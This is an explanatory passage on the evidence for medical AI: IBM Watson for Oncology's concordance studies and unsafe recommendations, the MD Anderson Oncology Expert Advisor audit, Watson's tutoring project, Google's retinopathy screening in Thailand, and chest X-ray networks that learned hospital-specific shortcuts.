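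The result also depended on which patients the researchers counted. One Chinese lung cancer study began with 182 patients and dropped 33 whose cases Watson did not support. Of the remaining 149, 65.8% received a treatment that Watson rated acceptable. Counting the 33 as disagreements would have lowered the figure to about 54%.

### Local drugs, insurance and habits

That lung cancer study also shows that a disagreement might have little to do with medical judgement. Chinese doctors often used two drugs, icotinib and Endostar, that Watson did not offer. Adding both to its list would raise agreement from 65.8% to an estimated 93.2%, without any change in how the doctors treated their patients.

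At the Korean hospital that Choi and colleagues studied, doctors chose treatments outside Watson's "recommended" category for 38 patients. Half of these patients received the drug S-1 alone after surgery, a drug that Korean doctors, unlike American doctors, routinely use for stomach cancer. In other cases, the national health insurance did not cover the drugs Watson suggested. Kim and colleagues describe patients with advanced rectal cancer for whom Watson and the doctors both recommended the drug regorafenib. Some received older chemotherapy instead because regorafenib was expensive and the insurance did not pay for it.

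Other disagreements concerned things that a doctor could find out but the system could not. Zhou and colleagues describe a colon cancer patient for whom Watson did not recommend a standard drug combination because of a poor kidney test result. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the drugs. Another patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The standard treatment might have caused the tuberculosis to spread fatally, so the doctors treated the infection first.

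IBM said that hospitals could adapt the product to local practice. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand did so, using Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Nan Chen, who managed the programme there, told STAT that the doctors were not much interested in hearing back the guidance they had just put in. Adapting the system to a hospital's own practice should raise its concordance score, but the doctors there also learn less from it.

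### Why agreement cannot show a benefit

If Watson and a tumour board agree on 84 of 100 patients, Watson changes nothing for those 84, and the concordance score is 84% whether Watson is right about all of the other 16 or none of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that concordance does not show a clinical benefit such as longer survival. It also does not show whether doctors make better decisions with the system's help.

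The usual way of counting agreement was also lenient. A system got credit whenever the doctors' choice was among its acceptable options, and lost nothing for listing many. One that marked every treatment "for consideration" would score 100%. High agreement was not new either. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of such systems for cancer, lists 93.2% for a breast cancer program called MATE, about the same as Watson in India. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch evaluation plan, describes a plain count of agreements as inadequate and proposes grading Watson's advice on each treatment from −2 to +2 against the national guidelines.

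Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, examined whether Watson's recommendation or the doctors' choice was right when the two differed. IBM funded the study and employed some of the researchers. They paired 313 of Watson's "recommended" treatments with those doctors at Bumrungrad had given the same patients. The treatments were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

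Both treatments were acceptable in 219 pairs (70%), including the identical ones. Among these, the panel preferred Watson's treatment 18 times and the doctors' 14 times. Both were unacceptable in 28 pairs. Of the remaining 66, only the doctors' treatment was acceptable in 47 and only Watson's in 19. If the doctors had followed Watson in all 66, they would have corrected 19 decisions and made 47 worse.

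This is much better evidence than a concordance score, though the design favoured each side in some way. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, which helped its doctors. The researchers included only patients for whom the treatments Watson suggested were available in Thailand, which removed one of Watson's most common problems abroad. The 19 corrections show that Watson could catch poor decisions by specialists, but a doctor would have had difficulty telling those 19 from the other 47.

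Mao and colleagues found that, among their 175 patients, the risk of death during the study was nearly three times as high when the treatment differed from Watson's advice, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 6.1 times. But agreement with Watson was 87.5% for patients at stage I and 47.1% at stage IV, when people are much more likely to die. A statistical model can adjust for stage, but it is harder to adjust for the other reasons why doctors and patients departed from standard treatment, which included other illnesses, lack of money and lack of support at home. All of these can shorten a life whatever Watson recommends. Mao and colleagues therefore called for a randomised trial.

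### The trials that IBM did not run

When STAT investigated Watson for Oncology in 2017, it found no independent study of whether the product worked, and IBM had not run a clinical trial of its own. Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require one. Every study but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both.

Andrew Norden, an oncologist and former deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson health division, told STAT that a trial was unnecessary. Nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes, Norden said, and bringing the best information to a medical decision was "a no-brainer". The comparison is weak because a parachute's benefit is obvious: almost everyone who jumps without one dies. Two cancer treatments may differ by a few months of survival, or only in their side effects, so doctors run trials to find out which is better.

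Norden was franker in slides from June 2017, while still working at IBM, than in public. Fierce Biotech's *Study: IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options 90% of the time* reported that Norden had said the Indian study validated the system as useful. In the slides, Norden described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden expected experienced users to want evidence that the product saved money, improved the quality of care or helped doctors follow guidelines, and thought it unlikely to do any of these in its current form. Norden also warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and might seriously damage the business.

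These are one executive's views, and STAT saw only portions of the presentations. Still, Norden co-authored the Indian study and knew how the company had gathered its evidence. The warning also points to a problem with timing. IBM could have learned what to fix from a disappointing trial before the launch, but once hospitals were paying for the product, it could lose customers over the same result.

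### The unsafe recommendations

Norden's slides also reported that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the example STAT described, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label prominently warns against giving it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

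The man was hypothetical. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it, and STAT found no mention of harm to anyone in the documents. The hospital pointed out that testing is meant to find errors, but this one was basic, and a version of the product was already on sale when the tests produced it. The panel in Thailand later objected to a similar suggestion for a real patient with advanced lung cancer, partly because bevacizumab would have added a risk of bleeding. That patient's doctors had not seen Watson's advice and had chosen a treatment that did not include bevacizumab.

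The slides attributed the problems to Watson's training, including the small number of cases and the reliance on a few specialists' opinions. They also included customer complaints. A doctor at Jupiter said the hospital had bought the product for marketing and in the hope that it would improve, but could not use it for most cases.

*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) includes IBM's reply that STAT's account was "not an accurate or timely representation". IBM said that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. It had also issued 11 new versions of the software in a year and added national treatment guidelines. Adding the guidelines addressed one of the criticisms in the slides, which were a year old by then, and the errors they listed may well have been fixed.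 The hospital and patient numbers reflect how widely IBM had sold its products and don't measure how often the advice was right.

### Help for doctors who were not specialists

The best argument for Watson was that most cancer patients are not treated at a place like Memorial Sloan Kettering. McNamara and colleagues tested whether it could help doctors outside their own speciality. They prepared descriptions of 88 women with breast cancer and showed selections to three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers. Each doctor chose a treatment, saw Watson's advice and then chose again.

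| Doctors | Acceptable to Watson, before seeing its advice | Acceptable to Watson, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer specialists | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Other oncologists | 75.5% | 95.3% |

The specialists rarely changed their decisions, while the others changed theirs in 39% of cases. But the study measured improvement by agreement with Watson, so a doctor who copied Watson's advice every time would have scored 100%. The specialists' own choices are a better standard. They had agreed with Watson in 87.9% of the full set of cases without seeing its advice, so a doctor who switched to Watson's recommendation was usually switching to what the specialists had chosen.

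But the other oncologists ended up agreeing with Watson more often than the specialists did, which suggests they sometimes followed it where a specialist would not have. In one such case, an 85-year-old woman had cancer in five lymph nodes. Watson recommended hormone treatment and all three specialists chose chemotherapy, but the study can't show which was right.

Suwanvecho and colleagues cite another study, in which a tumour board used Watson for difficult breast cancer cases. The board changed its decision in 5% of these cases, and the share of its decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This evidence is more convincing because the decisions were measured against a published guideline rather than against Watson itself, but it does not show whether the patients did any better.

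The need was greatest where there were no specialists. Chen, whose company was the majority owner of a hospital in Mongolia's capital, told STAT that doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The hospital had no oncologists. STAT gave no figures on how the patients fared, though they quite plausibly did better than they would have with a generalist working alone. But these doctors were also the least able to notice a dangerous suggestion, and IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering had always relied on the treating doctor to catch mistakes.

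Doctors at several hospitals also said that Watson saved time. In a Chinese study of 30 patients with colon cancer, getting a report from Watson took an average of 7.3 minutes, compared with 15.5 for a discussion among specialists. S. P. Somashekhar, who led the Indian study, told STAT that for every case the tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for. A doctor in Taiwan valued seeing survival figures for each treatment without having to search for them. At the first Korean hospital to adopt the product, the head of the Watson programme said that Watson helped junior doctors challenge their seniors because everyone in the room could see the evidence.

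Most of these benefits came from finding and displaying research, which was closer to what the original Watson had been built to do. They did not depend on the coloured grades. Jupiter's doctors gave a mixed report on whether the benefits were worth the fee and the time staff spent typing in data. On the day STAT visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy that the doctors had already chosen for a 73-year-old patient. One of them said that the articles Watson supplied added some confidence in the choice, but that they had learned nothing new from it.

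*What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that IBM stopped offering Watson for Oncology around the end of 2020, along with Watson for Genomics, which searched research papers for treatments that might suit a patient's gene mutations. The meta-analysis and the blinded comparison from Thailand both came out in the first months of 2021, after IBM had withdrawn the product. Zhou and colleagues still called for large randomised trials, and Suwanvecho and colleagues for studies of patients' long-term health.

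## The MD Anderson project and IBM's business decisions

In 2012 the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, one of IBM's first hospital partners, began working with the company on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a more ambitious system than Watson for Oncology. The Advisor was meant to read patients' records itself, so that staff wouldn't have to type in the details, and to search the medical literature and suggest treatments and clinical trials. In *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), MD Anderson announced that its doctors would soon use the system against leukaemia and that the hospital hoped to extend it to all its clinics.

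### Reading a patient's record

Lynda Chin, the cancer researcher who led the project, described its problems to STAT in the investigation that Scientific American republished. The first was the doctors' messy notes. "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," Chin said.

For example, a doctor might write that a patient will start a drug on Monday, then write a week later that the drug is on hold because of a low blood count. Someone might then copy an old list of medicines that includes it. To find out whether the patient ever took the drug, a reader has to put the notes in order and decide which to believe.

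The project team published its results in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*. The team used only past records and established the correct answers for about 1,000 patients.

| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Extracting facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis | F1 score of 90–96% |
| Extracting facts that do, such as the history of treatment | F1 score of 63–65% |
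| Suggesting approved treatments | 99.9% recall, 88% precision |
| Finding trials the patient could join | 97.9% recall, 96.9% precision |

The F1 score combines precision, which, as in the quiz, is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. If the two are equal, an F1 score of 64% means that the system misses more than a third of the true facts and gets more than a third of the facts it reports wrong. That is a serious weakness in cancer care, where the next treatment often depends on which treatments the patient has already had.

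The treatment suggestions look much better. The system almost never missed an approved option, though about one in eight of its suggestions was wrong by the team's own standard. But an oncologist has to choose one treatment, so a list of approved options is only a starting point.

Other hospitals had the same trouble with records. At the Cleveland Clinic, the physician Neil Mehta was working with IBM on software to condense records into a form that doctors and Watson could use. "We are not there yet," Mehta told IEEE Spectrum in 2015. Mike Barborak, one of Watson's engineers, said in the same article that handing Watson hundreds of pages of records and asking for a diagnosis "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer". *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said that AI systems of the time could not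 handle ambiguity in medical text and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice.

### The pilot and the new records system

The Advisor nevertheless did well in a pilot test inside MD Anderson. Ars Technica quotes a University of Texas audit in which the hospital's cancer doctors reported an "accuracy of prediction near 90 percent" for lung cancer treatment. They also told the auditors that the system needed updating before testing could resume. The Advisor could no longer receive patient data because it was incompatible with MD Anderson's new electronic records software. Its information on drugs and clinical trials was also out of date.

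The 90% figure is hard to interpret. According to the trade magazine MM+M, IBM told Forbes that the system's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time and that the system "could have been deployed". If this is the figure the auditors heard, it is a concordance score and has the same limits as those for Watson for Oncology. It also came from one hospital's own test on one type of cancer.

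Forbes, as quoted by Best Practice AI, reported that the project began with one type of leukaemia, moved to another and then turned to lung cancer. Pilots originally planned at two other hospitals never took place. *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore's critical essay on the project, reports that Chin gave the auditors two reasons for this, a lack of interest from outside partners and the time needed for legal and security reviews of a system that stored patient data in the cloud.

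IBM withdrew its support in September 2016, and MD Anderson put the project on hold and invited bids from other companies.

### What the auditors examined

The University of Texas published the audit on 31 January 2017. Its title begins "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", and it estimated the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. Ars Technica reported that about $39 million had gone to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PwC, which was hired to write a business plan for the product.

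The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded most of the contracts without competition. It had set some fees just below the level that required approval by the university's governing board, and had paid invoices whether or not the contractors had delivered the work. It had spent donations that had not yet arrived, which left the project $11.59 million in deficit. Chin had run the project as research, outside the hospital's normal procedures for information technology. The auditors thought the technology department, which was well placed to deal with the change of records system, should have overseen it.

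Chin disputed much of this in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She admitted signing one contract change without authority, which she called a mistake that the hospital quickly corrected. But she said the contractors had delivered what they owed, although not exactly as the contract had described it 18 months earlier, because research plans change. She also said the hospital's senior technology managers attended the project's weekly meetings and could have objected. She considered the Advisor "a success technically". The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that such a project could count as research, but wrote that MD Anderson had to keep better records to support its payments.

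Chin had left MD Anderson in April 2015, 17 months before IBM withdrew, so she had no first-hand experience of the project's last phase. The hospital's president, Ronald DePinho, also defended the project's "pioneering accomplishments", but he was Chin's husband and had his own record to protect.

The auditors did not judge whether the technology worked, as IBM executive Louisa Roberts pointed out in BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector*. She was right that critics could not use the audit as proof that Watson had failed, but neither could IBM use it as proof of success, because the auditors had relayed what the doctors told them about the pilot and had not tested the software.

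### A famous brand with little to sell

After the *Jeopardy!* match, IBM's customers wanted a Watson of their own. But IBM "had little to sell", as Lohr reported in The New York Times in 2021. Its executives looked for a business to build around the brand and chose health care, the largest industry in the United States. Ginni Rometty, then the chief executive, compared the plan to IBM's work on the Apollo 11 mission. "Our moon shot will be the impact we have on health care," Rometty said. "I'm absolutely positive about it."

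Two IBM scientists had advised caution. David Ferrucci told colleagues that his team had built Watson to recognise patterns of words and predict the answers to quiz questions, and that it might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. Ferrucci recalled that they listened politely, but "it wasn't the marketing message". He left IBM the following year. Martin Kohn recommended starting with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a particular patient would react badly to a particular drug, and leaving cancer treatment alone, but he said he was told he didn't understand.

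Both men were speaking ten years later, when everyone knew the outcome, and people tend to remember their doubts better than their enthusiasm. But Ferrucci was also careful in his papers from the time about what the system could do, and Kohn's 2012 presentation listed the ways in which the quiz was easier than medicine.

Some evidence suggests that Kohn's approach would have worked better. BioWorld describes a feasibility study in which Watson for Clinical Trial Matching, a separate product, cut the time needed to check a patient's eligibility for a trial from 110 minutes to 24. At the University of North Carolina, oncologists who had watched the quiz assumed that Watson was a machine for answering questions, while IBM's engineers struggled with gaps in the hospital's genetic data. Norman Sharpless, who ran the cancer centre, told Lohr that the two sides "talked past each other for about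 a year". They then settled on a task that suited Watson, searching research papers, and this work became Watson for Genomics. It sometimes found treatments that the doctors might have missed. But IBM dropped that product too, so a narrower task would not have guaranteed commercial success.

IBM also needed a large business soon. By September 2017, IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, according to STAT. A tool that predicted reactions to one drug would hardly have changed that. Lohr's sources said that most of the company's top managers had come up through sales and services, and that people who had built products might have seen how closely Watson was tied to the quiz. IBM bought television advertisements in which Watson chatted with Bob Dylan and Serena Williams.

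IBM sold Watson in a way that made early disappointment less costly for the company. Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, reports that some large companies found they would be buying a set of technologies that somebody had to assemble on site after preparing the data. That was good for IBM's consulting business. At MD Anderson, the contract that Dinsmore quotes promised IBM about a third of the value the hospital gained from a working system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, so IBM had good reason to want the Advisor to succeed. But by the time the project stopped, IBM had already received about $39 million, as much as the minimum fee would have brought in over seven years.

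### What the hospitals gained

A hospital that competes for patients, donors and researchers benefits from the publicity as soon as it announces a partnership with Watson, years before anyone can tell whether the system works. Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) opened with the first moon landing and presented the Advisor as work in the same spirit. MD Anderson had made the system part of its "Moon Shots Program" the year before.

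Dinsmore suspects a more commercial motive. MD Anderson runs more clinical trials than any other cancer centre, and drug companies usually pay for trial patients' treatment, so software that matched patients to trials could have brought in business. This guess fits the fee in the contract, which was based on the assumption that the system would produce value IBM could share. Dinsmore also suggests that a donor's $50 million pledge made the team less careful about its budget.

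No regulator required a rigorous test, and neither side had much reason to pay for one. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist who has written a book on medical AI, told STAT that a trial of Watson for Oncology was "too risky" for IBM, because a marginal benefit would be bad news for the whole company. A clearly positive trial might have won over some of the European hospitals that had turned the product down, but IBM would have had to be quite confident in the product to risk one.

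### Management or technology?

Dinsmore blames the MD Anderson failure on poor leadership. In this view, a competent manager would have talked to possible users first, followed the hospital's purchasing rules and planned for the new records system. Dinsmore argues that Chin's technical obstacles were all foreseeable and that messy records cannot have caused the failure, because 18 months into the project the team asked for another $14 million to cover five more types of leukaemia. The doctors also reported 90% accuracy before incompatible software halted the project, which supports Dinsmore's view.

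The request for money is weak evidence that the project was working, since teams often expand projects that are in trouble, sometimes without realising they are. The results on treatment histories are better evidence, and they favour the view that the technology fell short, because better purchasing would not have raised an F1 score of 64%. The Cleveland Clinic, which had neither MD Anderson's contracts nor its leadership, also had difficulty getting Watson to make sense of records.

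IBM did manage to sell Watson for Oncology, which relied on people for much of the work of reading records and choosing treatments. MD Anderson had wanted a machine to do far more of that work.

A third explanation is that Watson lacked data. According to an article in MIT's Technology Review that Darrow cites, most of Watson's problems in health care came from a shortage of suitable data, not from the technology. Chin told STAT that this shortage finally stopped her team from improving on existing care. She said even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient responded to a treatment and which suffered side effects. More records would have helped only if software could read them accurately, so the shortage of data is hard to separate from the weakness in reading text.

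Both management and technology failed at MD Anderson, probably with different effects. Even a well-run project would have struggled to build the Advisor that the hospital announced in 2013, because software could not yet read a patient's history reliably. Good managers would have discovered this sooner and for much less than $62 million. Choosing the task was also a management decision. Shane Greenstein, who co-wrote a Harvard Business School case study of the project, told Lohr that the partners "chose the highest bar possible, real-time cancer diagnosis, with an immature technology".

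### Watson as a tutor

IBM tried to turn Watson into a teacher at about the same time, with different managers and partners. According to *A Cautionary AI tale* (Toppo, 2024), Satya Nitta, the IBM researcher in charge, persuaded the company to spend more than $100 million and assembled 130 technologists to build a tutor that could hold a conversation with any child. IBM's partners were Sesame Workshop, which imagined a talking Elmo doll, and the publisher Pearson, which predicted in 2016 that college students would soon be able to talk to Watson as they studied.

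Nitta's team tested its lessons on students in classrooms and in the laboratory, asking them to answer in their own words. Some typed "IDK" ("I don't know"), and others gave shorter and shorter answers. The team concluded that Watson had "little to no discernible impact" on learning, and the project was essentially over by 2017.

Kristen DiCerbo, an educational psychologist who worked on Pearson's side, saw a more basic problem. About 20 of her colleagues trained Watson on thousands of student answers to textbook questions. Watson seemed to work at first, but when a student asked something the team had not expected, it gave no answer or one that made no sense. This was another distribution shift, and it was hard to prepare for because students can ask a tutor anything.

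The tutor supports the technological explanation of Watson's failures. Nitta had warned IBM that the work would take 25 years, and the team measured learning and stopped when it found almost none, as good managers should. In 2022 DiCerbo, by then at the education non-profit Khan Academy, tried an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that it could keep up the kind of open conversation that Watson never managed. Nitta was still unconvinced in 2024. He thought the harder problem was getting children to keep using a tutor, and he wanted several years of independent research before he would believe that a chatbot had solved it.

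### The sale of Watson Health

IBM had made Watson Health a separate business in 2015 and spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and scans for hundreds of millions of patients. Truven Health, the largest purchase Darrow mentions, cost $2.6 billion. The purchases brought IBM a lot of data and substantial income but did not rescue its cancer products. According to a later article in MM+M, more than a dozen partners and customers had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson by 2018. In 2021 Watson Health had revenue of nearly $1 billion a year but was still not making a profit.

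In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of the business, including Truven, to the private equity firm Francisco Partners for a reported $1 billion. The sale closed that June, and the new owner named the company Merative.

IBM kept the Watson name for software that did more ordinary work, such as answering routine questions from an insurance company's customers. For Lohr's article, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tested this software on standard language tasks, such as picking out the names of people and places in a text. It matched and sometimes beat the equivalent services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those scores were more useful to a buyer than the *Jeopardy!* victory, because customer-service software has to pick out names.

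## Image-reading AI in eye clinics and radiology departments

MD Anderson's Advisor had to piece together a patient's history from years of messy notes. An eye photograph or a chest X-ray is much easier for a computer to handle. All the information arrives at once in a standard format, and a specialist can often tell what the image shows without reading anything else about the patient. Neural networks had improved rapidly at labelling ordinary photographs since 2012, and by 2016 researchers were getting impressive results with medical images.

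### Google's test on eye photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early, so most guidelines recommend yearly checks. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and a trained grader examines the photo for signs of disease.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network at Google to do the grading. They used 128,175 photographs from the United States and India, and a group of 54 eye doctors gave each one three to seven grades. The network had to recognise "referable" disease, meaning disease serious enough to need a specialist. The researchers then tested it on new photographs and took the majority view of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer.

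Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it clears. The network gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and its operator sets the threshold for a referral. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

| Test photographs | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EyePACS-1, from US screening sites | High | 90.3% | 98.1% |
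| EyePACS-1, from US screening sites | Low | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2, from French hospitals | High | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2, from French hospitals | Low | 96.1% | 93.9% |

About 78 of every 1,000 photographs in the American set showed referable disease. At the low threshold, the network would find 76 of them, miss two and raise 61 false alarms. At the high threshold, it would find 70, miss eight and raise about 18 false alarms. A screening service will usually prefer the low threshold, because an unnecessary trip to a specialist is less serious than a missed case, which may lead to loss of sight.

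The correct answers were themselves a matter of opinion. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the diseased photographs in the American set.

The scores also leave out 1,158 American photographs, about 12% of the set, that were not clear enough to grade fully. When the team counted these as cases for referral, specificity at the low threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. The French photographs were unusually good, with only three of 1,748 left out. A quarter of the training photographs that the team checked for quality were not fully gradable.

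Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, followed Google's published method to train their own network on photographs that anyone could download. They compared it with Google's by AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Google's network had scored 0.99 on both test sets, but theirs scored 0.951 on the American photographs and 0.853 on the French ones.

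Voets and colleagues had only one grade per photograph, which may explain part of the difference between their result and Google's. Google's researchers suggested to them that a network trained on a single collection can fit that collection's cameras and patients too closely. Voets and colleagues don't think their result invalidates Google's, but a hospital can't expect an AUC of 0.99 from another company's network just because it uses the same method.

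Google's system did well on photographs from a new country. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. For referable disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for human graders. Again, the test included only photographs good enough to grade.

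### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had good reason to want such a system. It had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the system arrived. Nurses took the photographs, and most felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how badly. They emailed the normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for results. Google's system could in principle give an answer within ten minutes.

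Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the system. A separate study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had reasonably designed it to reject poor images rather than risk grading them wrongly. But nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and some pictures came out blurred or had dark areas. Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This annoyed nurses who could see no disease in the picture, and some lost time trying to retake or edit it.

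Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 80 have referable disease, and the system rejects photographs from 200. The rule would send all 200 to a specialist because of poor picture quality, more than twice the number who have the disease.

Clinics outside Thailand also produce ungradable images. MDedge reported on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

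Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the clinics had to upload every photograph to Google's computers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds and that the connection sometimes failed. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

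All of these problems could have happened even if the system had been right about every photograph it graded. Google's team dealt with some of them during the study. Eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs together with the patients' records, and referred only the patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The nurses also saw benefits in the system. Several were frustrated that doctors dismissed their readings and hoped its results would support theirs. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

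### Use in Thailand's national programme and beyond

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme. The system gave its result on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard.

In ordinary clinics, the system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the photographs. Specificity was about 95% for both. These figures aren't directly comparable with Google's from 2016, which also counted milder disease.

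The system and the clinics together referred 31.5% of patients, whether for retinopathy, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million people with diabetes and referred them at that rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment. That is more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist, although other eye doctors could see many of them. The study ended in March 2020, just before Google published the lessons from its fieldwork, so it can't show how much any later changes have helped.

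Google's system has since gone into wider use. According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, it has screened more than 200,000 patients, in places from cities in the European Union to villages in India. Google Research says patients at clinics run with its partners can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. US regulators approved a rival product, IDx-DR, in 2018.

These numbers are still small beside those of England's national programme, which relied on human graders. By 2017–18 it was screening 2.2 million people a year, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Retinopathy had been the leading officially recorded cause of blindness among working-age people in England for at least 50 years, but by 2009–10 it no longer was. England achieved this by getting most people with diabetes to attend screening. AI is likely to help most in countries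 that have too few graders to copy England, provided that the patients it refers can get treatment.

Google's system is therefore as accurate in the clinic now as it was in the test, at least on photographs that it accepts. The gap in speed and convenience has probably narrowed. The Thai study did not follow patients for long enough to show whether fewer people go blind.

### Hinton's forecast and the chest X-ray results

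Radiologists read a far wider range of images than eye graders do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

A result from the following year seemed to support this. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced CheXNet, a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, and claimed "radiologist-level" detection in the title of their paper. They trained and tested the network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research centre with its own hospital.

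In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reproduced CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one version on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, then measured each version's AUC on X-rays not used to train it.

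| Source of training X-rays | AUC at the same source | AUC elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

When Zech and colleagues tested the version trained on both hospitals' X-rays on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.733 for the NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. Those scores are about the same as those of the versions trained on one hospital, although it looks much better than them when the two hospitals' X-rays are tested together.

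The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. A neural network could easily learn to do something similar. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it correctly classified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

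To confirm this, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on their X-rays and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' X-rays but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's, so anyone choosing a network by its score at the training hospitals would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana.

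The loss matters more in practice than it looks from the AUC. If the version trained on both hospitals were set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it could clear 71% of the healthy patients at those hospitals but only 23% of those in Indiana. A radiologist there would still have had to read more than three-quarters of the healthy patients' X-rays.

The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, and the drop was statistically significant in only three of the five comparisons. The hospitals also labelled pneumonia differently. But the results of the experiment with controlled pneumonia rates are hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as a clue.

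More X-rays from the same hospitals would not have revealed this distribution shift. Even a network built for a single hospital can learn the wrong clue. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Other researchers had noticed that many NIH X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A network that learned to find the tube could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

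### Radiologists' jobs ten years later

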